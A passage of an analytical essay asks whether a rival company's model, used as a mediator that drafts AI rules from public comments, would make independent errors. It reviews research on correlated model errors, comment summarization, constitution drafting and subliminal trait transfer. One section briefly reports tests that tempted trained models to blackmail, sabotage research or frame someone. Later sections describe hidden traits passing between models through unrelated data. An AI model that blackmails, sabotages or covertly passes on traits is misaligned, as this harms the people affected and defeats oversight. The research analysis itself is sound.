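variance of the average = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the models were independent, m of them would give an average with variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent opinions:

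m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey research, where you learn less from interviewing ten neighbours than ten strangers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) credits it to Kish (1965) and applies it to a panel of AI judges.

For three models with r = 0.78, a figure from a forecasting study described below, m is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.78), so they are equivalent to about 1.17 independent models. With r = 0.3, near the top of the range that study gives for human forecasters, m is about 1.9. Each additional model adds less, and m can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.3 for r = 0.78 and 3.3 for r = 0.3.

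Asking one model many times does not solve this problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings. For the model whose ratings were most correlated, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

The formula also misses any average error that the models share, because a correlation measures only whether errors vary together from case to case. If every model understated minority views by the same amount on every topic, r would not rise, and averaging a hundred models would not remove the error. This is a real possibility, because *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that all the summarizing models it tested under-represented minority opinions by similar amounts.

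For a mediator and a checker, the more useful quantity is how often both overlook the same objection. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each model misses 10% of objections, the share that both miss is 1% plus 9% times r, the correlation between their errors. With Chen's correlations for the mixed exam questions, two models from one company would both miss 5.8% of objections, and two from rival companies would both miss 5.1%. Both figures are much closer to the 10% of complete overlap than most people would guess on hearing that another company's model did the checking. The small gain from using a rival's model disappears if that model misses 15% of objections instead of 10%, because 6.4% would then get past both models.

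Gorbett and colleagues found the same thing in practice when they tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false statements. Besides reading the models' answers, they used probes, which are small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered r from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, r fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models one picks matters much more than whether they come from different families.

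### Exams, forecasts and judging

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how much models' mistakes overlap. It used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, HELM (71 models) and HuggingFace (349 models), to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On HELM, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

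Kim and colleagues then ran a regression to see which pairs of models agreed most. For two HELM models of average accuracy from different companies, the predicted agreement was 60.2%. Sharing a company added only 2.2 percentage points. On HuggingFace, sharing a company added 6.6 points and sharing an architecture added another 7.6. If both HELM models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, predicted agreement rose by 13.5 points, about six times the effect of sharing a company.

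This pattern is a problem for the proposal, since a developer would presumably want a rival's best model as its mediator. The pattern may arise because the questions strong models still get wrong tend to have one very tempting wrong answer. Choosing a model from a different company doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

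In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the prediction site Metaculus. The correlations between their errors were 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The average was 0.77, or 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for people and concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

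I think that conclusion is too strong, because of how the study defines an error.

 

An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every model's error contains the same outcome, and that alone makes the errors correlate. Suppose two forecasters pick probabilities independently and at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, on questions of which half come true. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the picks a variance of 0.04, so the forecasters' errors still correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86. The figure of 0.78 is the right one for estimating how much averaging would help, because averaging can't remove the part of the error that comes from the outcome. But it is poor evidence that the three models reason in similar ways, and the human range is a fair comparison only if the earlier research behind it measured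 errors in the same way.

Both studies used models that are now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested much newer ones on choosing the better of two answers, a task closer to a mediator's. For GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the average error correlation was 0.56 on a general test set and 0.60 on one about safety. Three such judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. When Hossain and colleagues added three Gemini models, the average correlation on the general set was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models, so by this measure choosing a rival's model added no independence.

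Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this. A wrong label counts as an error for every judge that got the question right. The three judges were right about 92% of the time on the general set, so a few wrong labels could account for a large share of their errors. If one label in 25 were wrong, the judges' errors would show a correlation of about 0.43 even if their real mistakes were unrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed their results, but they report this for a group of small models that were wrong far more often, so a few bad labels would make little difference.

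Errors by frontier models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models chose the wrong answer 34% of the time, compared with 11% for the frontier models. By the formula from Gorbett and colleagues, these averages imply that a frontier model and a small one would both be wrong on about 4.8% of questions, compared with about 5.3% for two frontier models from different companies. Using a small model as the checker would therefore give almost the same protection as using a second frontier model, but a person settling the disagreements would have about three times as much work, because the models would disagree on about 35% of questions instead of 11%.

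Small models also make similar mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 of them on estimating unfamiliar quantities and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors, which makes 30 answers about as informative as 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families.

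### Similar models or hard questions?

Two models can make the same mistakes because they are similar or because some questions are hard for any model. Suppose one comment in five is hard to interpret, and each model independently misreads half of the hard comments and none of the easy ones. Each model then misreads 10% of all comments, and both misread the same 5%, so the correlation between their errors is 0.44. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between models from different companies, but in this example the models are similar only in that the same comments are hard for both.

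Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make this objection to the whole literature in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. (Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.) The 2026 paper reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then checks whether models still agree more than those estimates predict. On HELM, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. On HuggingFace, some of it remained, and the models clustered by developer.

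But the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the method treats the questions in it as hard, and the results no longer show the resemblance. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, those models looked unrelated, but the resemblance reappeared when other companies' models were added. Jo and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the models on HELM are independent or so alike that the test can't detect it. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

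Hossain and colleagues also tried to adjust for difficulty, and the correlation between frontier models barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467 on the general set. But they measured difficulty by how well small models did. Since the small models' errors were almost unrelated to the frontier models', this adjustment couldn't have changed much.

Counting the objections that two models both miss doesn't require knowing why they both miss them. In the coin-flip example, both models get 5% of comments wrong, whether because the models are too alike or because those comments are hard. But the cause does affect the remedy. If the models are too alike, a more unusual model might help. If some comments are hard for every model, the developer should find those comments and have people read them.

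### Programs that failed together

Software engineers debated forty years ago whether programs written by separate teams make different mistakes. Some hoped to make critical software safer by having each team write its own version of a program and using the result that most versions produced, a method called N-version programming. The Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. The method's promised reliability depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

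*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing it with each other. Each program was then run on a million random cases. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, when independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126. The shared faults involved programs from both universities. For example, several students forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

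Knight and Leveson could reject the assumption that programs fail independently without knowing why they failed together, writing that "it merely matters that they do." They warned that their result came from one small program and didn't mean the method never worked. The method's supporters attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two later accused some critics of misdescribing the experiment.

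*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Of the agents' programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same cases in 65% of pairs from the same agent and 55% of pairs from different agents. The most common mistake was computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

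Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. But one program had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, and voting mostly removed outliers like that one. At the 95th percentile, the number of failures fell only from 429 to 419. In terms of the three-part model, voting removed much of the run's part and left the shared part.

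A broader test was somewhat more favorable to mixing models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Majority voting among programs from different models achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with less than 30% when all the programs came from one model.

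### Public comments have no answer key

All of these tasks have a right answer, or at least a reference answer, but two careful people could summarize the same thousand opinions differently without either being wrong. Some failures are still clear enough to count, such as leaving out an objection that fifty people made, and the formula for two models both being wrong applies to those. It works less well for emphasis and tone, where people may not agree on when a choice becomes a mistake.

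Errors in mediation probably also have different causes from errors in exams. A model usually fails an exam question because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly, and companies are all working to fix the same weaknesses. Deciding which complaints to mention depends more on taste, which each company shapes in its own way. The choice of developer could therefore affect errors more in mediation than in exams. An experiment in which six model families wrote constitutions for AI agents points in that direction, since each family's constitutions had their own recognisable themes.

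Other evidence suggests that models from different developers make similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which takes judgment about free text. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the predicted correlation between errors was 0.65, and sharing a company made no statistically significant difference. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because every model's errors were measured against the same ones, and a strange rating would make all the models appear wrong at once.

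Drafting rules is closer to open-ended writing, and *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended requests, sometimes sharing whole phrases. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the original study compared these answers with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ more. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% still passed the original study's similarity threshold. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the shared request may not explain all of the similarity, but the critique doesn't settle how much remains. Similarity also doesn't show that models make the same mistakes, because two accurate summaries of the same comments should look alike.

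A developer could directly measure how often different companies' models make the same mistakes. People would read a few hundred comments and list the objections that any fair summary should include. Several companies' models would then summarize the same comments, and the developer would record which objections each model left out and count how often two models left out the same one. The test should include at least two separately trained models from one company, so that the developer can distinguish differences between companies from differences between training runs.

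## Does changing the mediator change what the public is reported to want?

A direct test of the proposal would give the same public comments to several companies' models, have each one draft rules for an AI model, and ask the public which rules they prefer. Nobody appears to have done this. Researchers have tested parts of this process by having different companies' models summarize the same comments, work out rules from the same choices, and run the same kind of discussion. Changing the model clearly changes the wording and emphasis of the results. There is much less evidence that it makes them fairer, or that switching companies has a larger effect than switching models within one company.

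### The same comments, sorted by four models

In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium to classify 1,260 public comments on a proposed US rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food stamps. For each comment, each model identified whether the writer supported the rule and named the main argument in a word or two.

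All four models were good at telling support from opposition, matching human labels 93% to 96% of the time on a sample of 150 comments. But they rarely agreed on what argument a comment made. Even after software had grouped labels with similar meanings, all four models gave a comment the same theme only 1.4% of the time. For 78% of comments, they gave three or four different themes between them.

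The 1.4% figure makes the disagreement look worse than it is. For a comment from a convenience store worker, the labels were "small store burden", "Inventory waste" and, from two models, "small business impact". None of these would badly mislead a reader. Najera and colleagues also don't report how often four runs of one model would agree. They do report that, on a scale where 1 means identical lists, the overlap between lists of labels averaged 0.03 for different models and 0.13 for one model given differently worded prompts. Changing the model therefore changed the labels more than rewording the prompt did, but one model's labels still varied widely between prompts.

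In a second, more informative test, the models had to choose from 17 categories that nutrition researchers had already drawn up for these comments. All four now agreed on 30% of comments. On the sample with human labels, Gemini chose the right category 70% of the time, GPT 63%, Llama 55% and Mistral 41%. Ten repeat runs gave nearly the same figures for each model, so the gaps aren't due to chance. A developer could use any of the four to count supporters and opponents, but would get noticeably different answers about why people objected, which usually matters more for drafting rules.

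This study used only one model per company, and the Llama and Mistral models were older than the other two. The gaps could therefore come mostly from differences in ability rather than from who made the models.

DeliberationBank, the dataset behind *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, helps to separate the two because it includes several models from some companies. It holds 3,000 opinions, 300 on each of ten questions about topics such as tipping, tariffs and compulsory vaccination. It also holds 4,500 judgments from people who wrote their own opinion on one of the questions and then judged a summary of other people's. They rated how well the summary represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The researchers trained a small model to predict these judgments, then used it to score summaries by 18 models.

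| Company | Models tested | Overall score, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 0.571 to 0.622 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 0.614 to 0.615 |
| Alibaba | 8 | 0.550 to 0.609 |
| Google | 2 | 0.594 to 0.605 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.594 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 0.576 to 0.580 |

One point on the five-point scale people used corresponds to 0.125 here, so the best and worst models were about 0.6 of a point apart. The models differed by only about 0.02, or a sixth of a point, on neutrality, and by 0.05 to 0.1 on representativeness and the other two measures.

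The best models from the six companies have scores that differ by up to 0.042, while the scores of OpenAI's three models differ by up to 0.051. A developer could therefore lose more by using a weak model of its own than by switching to another company's best one. Moving from GPT-5 (0.617) to Claude Opus 4 (0.614) would have made no detectable difference. These models date from 2025 or earlier. On the five models whose summaries people had judged, the scorer's ranking for representativeness correlated at only 0.60 with the human ranking, so small differences between companies on that measure mean little.

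### Minority views

Every model in DeliberationBank represented unusual opinions less well than common ones. The researchers used software to find opinions unlike the others on the same question. These scored 0.036 lower on representativeness than the rest across the ten questions, or about 0.3 of a point on the five-point scale. The gap ranged from 0.031 to 0.040 depending on the model. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the gap was 0.001.

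In each of two further surveys, 1,000 people said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. The summaries also represented people less well if they said yes, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and by about 0.02 on how AI had changed their lives. The two methods of identifying a minority picked out almost entirely different people, so the result doesn't depend on one definition.

Some of this gap is reasonable. A summary of a thousand opinions can't give three people as much space as six hundred, and some unusual opinions may be too niche to include, such as one the software flagged from someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha. The scorer may also cause part of the gap. If it underestimates how well summaries cover unusual opinions, every model will show a similar gap, and the comparison with random opinions wouldn't reveal the problem.

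If the gap is a real fault, changing developers won't do much to fix it. Switching from the model with the largest gap to the one with the smallest would close less than a quarter of it. Another developer's model has different quirks, but it has also learned to summarize by keeping what many people said and dropping what few people said. That tendency belongs to the shared part of the earlier breakdown of errors.

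The fault is also hard to notice, because a developer would probably ask another model to check the summaries. When the researchers had general-purpose models rate summaries that people had also rated, the correlations with human ratings never exceeded 0.4, so a model's ratings explain at most about 16% of the variation in people's. If the model's errors were random, averaging thousands of ratings would still reveal a 0.3-point gap. But a model that rates a summary as complete once it covers the main views will give high marks to summaries that leave people out, and collecting more of its ratings won't correct that.

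The 0.4 figure slightly understates how good the judges are. Only one person made each rating, and individual ratings are noisy, so even an excellent judge would score well below 1. The scorer that the researchers trained for the task reached about 0.48.

Changing the mediation procedure looks more promising than switching to another company's model. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) prompted models to think in terms of how many people held each opinion, and found that this made summaries fairer, especially with larger models. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) points out that smaller models may struggle to count opinions reliably. The Habermas Machine, another mediation procedure, overweighted minorities. Tessler and colleagues say that one could build such a system from Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude, so a developer could adopt the procedure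 while keeping its own model.

### Different rules from the same choices

The closest anyone has come to comparing rules is a small part of *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026). Its method starts from pairs of chatbot answers and a record of which answer in each pair a person preferred. A model suggests principles that might explain the choices, such as "prefer the answer with concrete examples", and then votes on each pair according to each principle. Software builds a constitution of 30 principles by repeatedly adding the principle that most improves the match between the principles' majority vote and people's choices.

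Clifford and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini to produce separate constitutions from the same conversations. DeepSeek's constitution emphasised relationships and understanding the user's concern, while GPT-4o-mini's focused more on inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice. When each model used its own constitution to predict unseen choices, DeepSeek was right 65.7% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 66.0%.

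OpenAI's automated loop kept a proposed amendment if it brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. Two quite different sets of rules can pass such a test equally well, and then the choice of drafting model determines which set is reported as what the public wants.

However, this is only one pair of runs, which Clifford and colleagues picked because the accuracies matched. The comparison doesn't show what happens when the same model drafts twice. Some of the principles, such as avoiding any mention of previous recipe failures, look like accidents of the sample, so a second DeepSeek run might also have produced a different list. The models also had to guess people's reasons from their choices, while a mediator that reads written explanations has less room to invent them.

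The study does include repeat runs for applying principles. When two models both marked a principle as applying to a pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time. A single model agreed with itself across repeat runs 80.5% of the time. So roughly 70% of the disagreement between models (19.5 of 28 percentage points) would occur even if the model stayed the same.

Switching to a different company's model had no visible further effect. Averaging the pairwise agreement figures from Clifford and colleagues gives 74% for models from different companies and 70% among OpenAI's four models. Leaving out the weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, raises these to 76% and 73%. The figures for individual pairs are imprecise, and OpenAI's models varied a lot in size, but the results don't suggest that a rival's model would interpret a rule more differently than another OpenAI model would.

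### Models that run the discussion or speak for people

A mediator can also influence people before they have settled on an opinion. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three people discuss how to divide real money among charities, with a model chairing. In the first study, with 204 people, each group had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini in turn, all with the same short prompt. Participants preferred Gemini and GPT, which wrote more than twice as much as Claude. How far the groups agreed did not differ significantly between models.

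The second study, with 675 people, compared groups chaired by Gemini, under one of two prompts, with groups that had no chair. The groups Gemini chaired gave 5.5 percentage points less to the Global Fund for Women under one prompt and 3.8 points less under the other. The transcripts suggest that Gemini gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. Parisi and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and with nine charities to look at, one large shift is more likely to appear by chance. But people also reported more trust in the process when Gemini chaired, so their approval wouldn't reveal the steering. Only Gemini chaired in that study, so another company's model might have steered just as much.

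The Google DeepMind study *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested models in another role, as representatives of people. In each of 5,947 simulated deliberations, five AI agents interviewed five simulated people and then argued on their behalf about how to divide a budget among four priorities, such as different ways to protect privacy from AI. Each agent ran on a different company's model. A separate model, the policy writer, revised the budget during the discussion.

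They measured an agent's influence by how close the final budget came to what its person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the four differences, in percentage points)

If a person wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not differ significantly. In another 6,000 deliberations using only Gemini models, the most and least influential were 1.3 points apart, a smaller gap than between different companies' models. Telling an agent to state the preferences of the person it represented in numbers raised its influence by more, about 2.5 points. Within the Gemini family, influence tended to rise with ability, so Claude's lead may also be due more to the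 model's ability than to which company made it.

The mediator in this study is the policy writer, which was always Gemini 3.6 Flash. Anthis and colleagues varied the representatives that argued before it, so their results don't measure the effect of changing the mediator. Even the ranking of the representatives might differ with another writer, since a Claude or GPT model might respond to different arguments. A test of the proposal would keep the representatives the same and change the writer.

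Anthis and colleagues also had 746 people try three processes, with Gemini models in every AI role. Satisfaction averaged 7.6 out of 10 when people joined the discussion themselves, alongside AI agents, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 when a single model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. The last process is the most like a developer's use of a mediator. People apparently want a larger part in the process, but the ratings can't show whether they care whose model runs it.

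### The missing experiment

A fairly simple experiment would settle most of this. Several mediators would write rules from real comments under the same conditions, and people would judge the rules without knowing which mediator wrote them.

The comments could come from the dataset that OpenAI released after its 2025 exercise, which includes people's rankings and their reasons. A fresh sample would be better, because the people who wrote the comments could then judge the drafts. Simulated citizens would not be accurate enough. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) compared simulated Koreans with national surveys on eight policy questions, using six models, in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. The simulated answers were off by 23 to 31 percentage points on average. No model correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups, such as the old and the young, more than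 half the time.

Each mediator would get the same comments, existing rules, instructions and length limit, and would draft the rules ten times. The models should be about equally capable, or the experiment will mostly measure differences in ability.

| Who drafts the rules | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| The governed model | How much drafts vary by chance |
| A separately trained model from the same developer | The effect of a new training run |
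| Models from at least two rivals | The additional effect of changing company |
| People | Whether the models share a fault |

OpenAI's researchers asked for comparisons between base models, but comparing one draft from each wouldn't be enough, because two drafts by the same model will also differ. The quantity to estimate is:

effect of changing the mediator = average difference between drafts by different mediators − average difference between drafts by the same mediator

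Counting different words would exaggerate the effect of changing the mediator, since two rules can have the same meaning in different words. It would be better to have the governed model apply each draft to a few hundred test questions and record how often its choice of answer changes. Suppose the choice changes on 10% of questions between two drafts by the governed model, and on 12% between one of its drafts and a rival model's. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives an effect of 2 percentage points from changing the mediator. The subtraction also removes most of the error caused by the governed model applying rules inconsistently, which inflates both figures.

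Knowing whether the rules differ doesn't show which are better, so people have to compare them. This could follow the method of Bell and colleagues, who showed 51 people two constitutions in random order and asked which they would prefer for themselves and which for governing AI across the US population. Forcing a choice matters because ratings of written rules tend to be high whatever the rules say. In an experiment by Anthis and colleagues, simulated people gave their own group's rules 4.65 out of 5 for representing their perspective, but also gave 3.97 to the rules of a group they had no part in.

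Detecting a 55% to 45% preference would take about 780 people making one choice each. The researchers should report the choices of people with minority views separately and count the objections each draft leaves out. They should also check whether the governed model's drafts are softer than the others on rules that would cost its developer money.

The result would favour the proposal if drafts by rivals' models differed from the governed model's by clearly more than chance, and people preferred them or found that they left out fewer objections. If a separately trained model from the same developer did equally well, there would be little reason to involve a competitor. The result would count against the proposal if the rivals' drafts differed from the governed model's no more than its own repeat drafts did, or if all the models left out the same objections and the human drafters included them.

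The drafts might also differ a lot without people preferring either one. Clifford and colleagues' two constitutions make this quite plausible. In that case, a rival's draft would be no more faithful than the developer's, and whoever chose the model would in effect choose the rules. It would be better to publish several drafts and let people decide between them.

Most of the money would go to paying people. Clifford and colleagues made about 350,000 model calls for their results and estimate that these cost $250.

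## Can the mediator's own traits pass into the governed model?

A developer trains the governed model on rules that the mediator helped write, so some of the mediator's habits could end up in the governed model. Some of this influence is visible in how the mediator words a rule and which complaints it stresses or leaves out. Some could also be hidden, because a model can pick up another model's traits from text unrelated to those traits, which researchers call subliminal learning.

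Hidden influence through the rule document itself is probably tiny. It is a more serious possibility when a model later writes training examples from the document, and using an outside mediator doesn't protect that step.

### From a draft to a trained model

Suppose many participants complain that the chatbot lectures them. The mediator drafts the rule "avoid unnecessary moral commentary", staff edit it, and the developer adopts it. The rule is too short to teach a model much, so another model, the generator, writes thousands of conversations in which it applies. In each conversation, the generator has to decide whether a moral comment is unnecessary and write an answer accordingly. The governed model learns from those answers.

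At Anthropic, the generator is Claude, which also writes documents that explain the constitution. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how they made one set of training examples, in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas:

1. They split the constitution into sections.
2. They generated scenarios in which a user has a difficult problem.
3. Claude drafted the user's message.
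4. Claude reviewed and improved that message.
5. A model answered it, with added instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the conversation next to the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

The final rewrite mattered most. A model trained on the full dataset misbehaved in about 1% of tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Without the rewrite, the rate was 19%, even though the first answers had also followed instructions based on the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues didn't try having another company's model do the rewrite, so their result shows how much the step matters, but not whether Claude's own traits pass through it.

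OpenAI has no single method for teaching the Model Spec, so its route from rules to training may be quite different.

### What people can see

Differences between rule documents carry over into the model trained on them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about their rules before the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which rules the earlier documents discussed. A mediator that adds its own emphasis to a draft could therefore change the governed model's behavior. People can catch this by comparing the draft with the raw comments. Omitting a rule also affects the model, because nobody generates training examples for it.

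The generator also has a lot of room to interpret the rules. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, wrote over 300,000 requests that set one principle against another, and found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in model specs. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI resolved these conflicts differently. An outside mediator's rules would presumably have gaps too. In the lecturing example, the word "unnecessary" came from the mediator, but the generator's interpretation determines what counts as unnecessary in thousands of cases.

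### Traits in unrelated data

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025. In their best-known experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to owls, then trained a "student", a copy of the same model, on the rest. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that the student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

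The numbers look random, but the instruction slightly changes how often the teacher writes each one. Suppose an ordinary model starts 10% of its sequences with a 7, and a model told to love owls starts 11% with a 7. A reader wouldn't notice the difference, but in a million sequences it means 110,000 sevens instead of 100,000, when chance would typically move the count by only about 300. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that such frequencies can transmit much of the trait. They built artificial sequences that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in one family of small models, Pythia, and 5% to 36% in another, OLMo.

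It is less obvious why learning to write more sevens should make a model like owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love an animal shifts the model's internal activity in roughly one direction, even while it is writing numbers. A student model trained to imitate those numbers learns nearly the same shift, which also changes what it says about animals. A different model represents animals differently, so the same numbers won't necessarily push it towards the same preference.

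This fits Cloud and colleagues' 2025 finding that transfer through number sequences largely required the teacher and student to share a base model, meaning the same trained model before the final rounds of fine-tuning. If that always held, it would be a strong argument for an outside mediator, because a rival's model, or one from a separate training run, could still bias the wording of the rules but couldn't pass on hidden traits.

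### Different models can still pass on traits

Results from 2026 show that traits can pass between models that don't share a base model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) told a Qwen model to love cats, had it write a million number sequences, and trained two student models on the sequences. The student that shared the teacher's base model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The other student, a Llama model, named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with 0 of 1,000 before training. They ran each setting only once, but a smaller version with two runs per student showed the same gap. Natural-language text has also carried traits from one model family to another.

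Tang and colleagues varied what the teacher and student had in common. They counted a run as a success if the student was more likely to name the teacher's preferred animal than every student in a comparison group, whose teachers had no such preference. The last column shows the median increase in that likelihood among successful runs.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase, percentage points |
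|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo models with different starting weights, same training corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

For the OLMo models, changing only the starting weights reduced the median increase by about two-thirds, and changing the corpus as well reduced it only a little further. So a separate training run by the same developer may give most of the protection against this kind of influence that a rival's model would. The developer would still have to show that the run was separate.

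Results varied widely around the averages. In one run with different starting weights and data order, the increase was 61 points. Transfer between two models could also be much stronger in one direction than in the other. These were mostly very small models without chat training, and the largest Pythia effects often came after so much training that the student got worse at ordinary text. Current commercial models could behave differently.

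Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Same-model pairs had no consistent advantage in that case. A mediator normally returns only text, so this result wouldn't affect an ordinary public-input exercise. It would matter if the developer also used the mediator's probabilities to train the governed model.

### Why a rule document is a poor carrier

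A mediator mainly restates what people said, and the closest experiment to this is by Gisler and colleagues. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins, gave it sentences on other subjects and asked for faithful paraphrases. After discarding paraphrases that changed the meaning or mentioned related words, they trained another copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. This copy named dolphins 19 points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model without the instruction. The difference was still 18 points when the original sentences insulted dolphins.

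So checking a summary for accuracy can't rule out hidden influence. But the effect ranged from 11 points for eagles to two or three for elephants and wolves, and the result for owls could have been chance. The teacher and student were also the same model, so the experiment is closer to a developer using its own model as mediator than to one using a rival's.

A rule document is also much smaller than these datasets. The 2026 version of Claude's constitution has about 34,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Constitutional adapters* (2026), or roughly 1,400 sentences at 24 tokens each. If a trait affected sentences as much as the habit of writing more sevens affected number sequences, a feature expected in 140 sentences would appear in 154. Chance alone typically moves that count by about 11. A real trait would leave many such traces, so the total signal could be stronger, but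 there would still be far less of it than in a million sequences. A mediator might also write only a few amendments rather than the whole document.

Quoting the rules repeatedly in training wouldn't make up for this. Feng and colleagues found that the number of different examples mattered much more than repetition. Most students trained 40 times on the same 10,000 sequences acquired less of the trait than students trained twice on 25,800 different ones.

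People also read and rewrite the rules, which would disturb any pattern in the mediator's word choice. The developer then gives the text to a generator, which writes new sentences in its own style. Nobody appears to have tested whether a hidden trait can survive these steps, but it seems unlikely to matter much compared with the rules' explicit content.

### Who writes the training examples?

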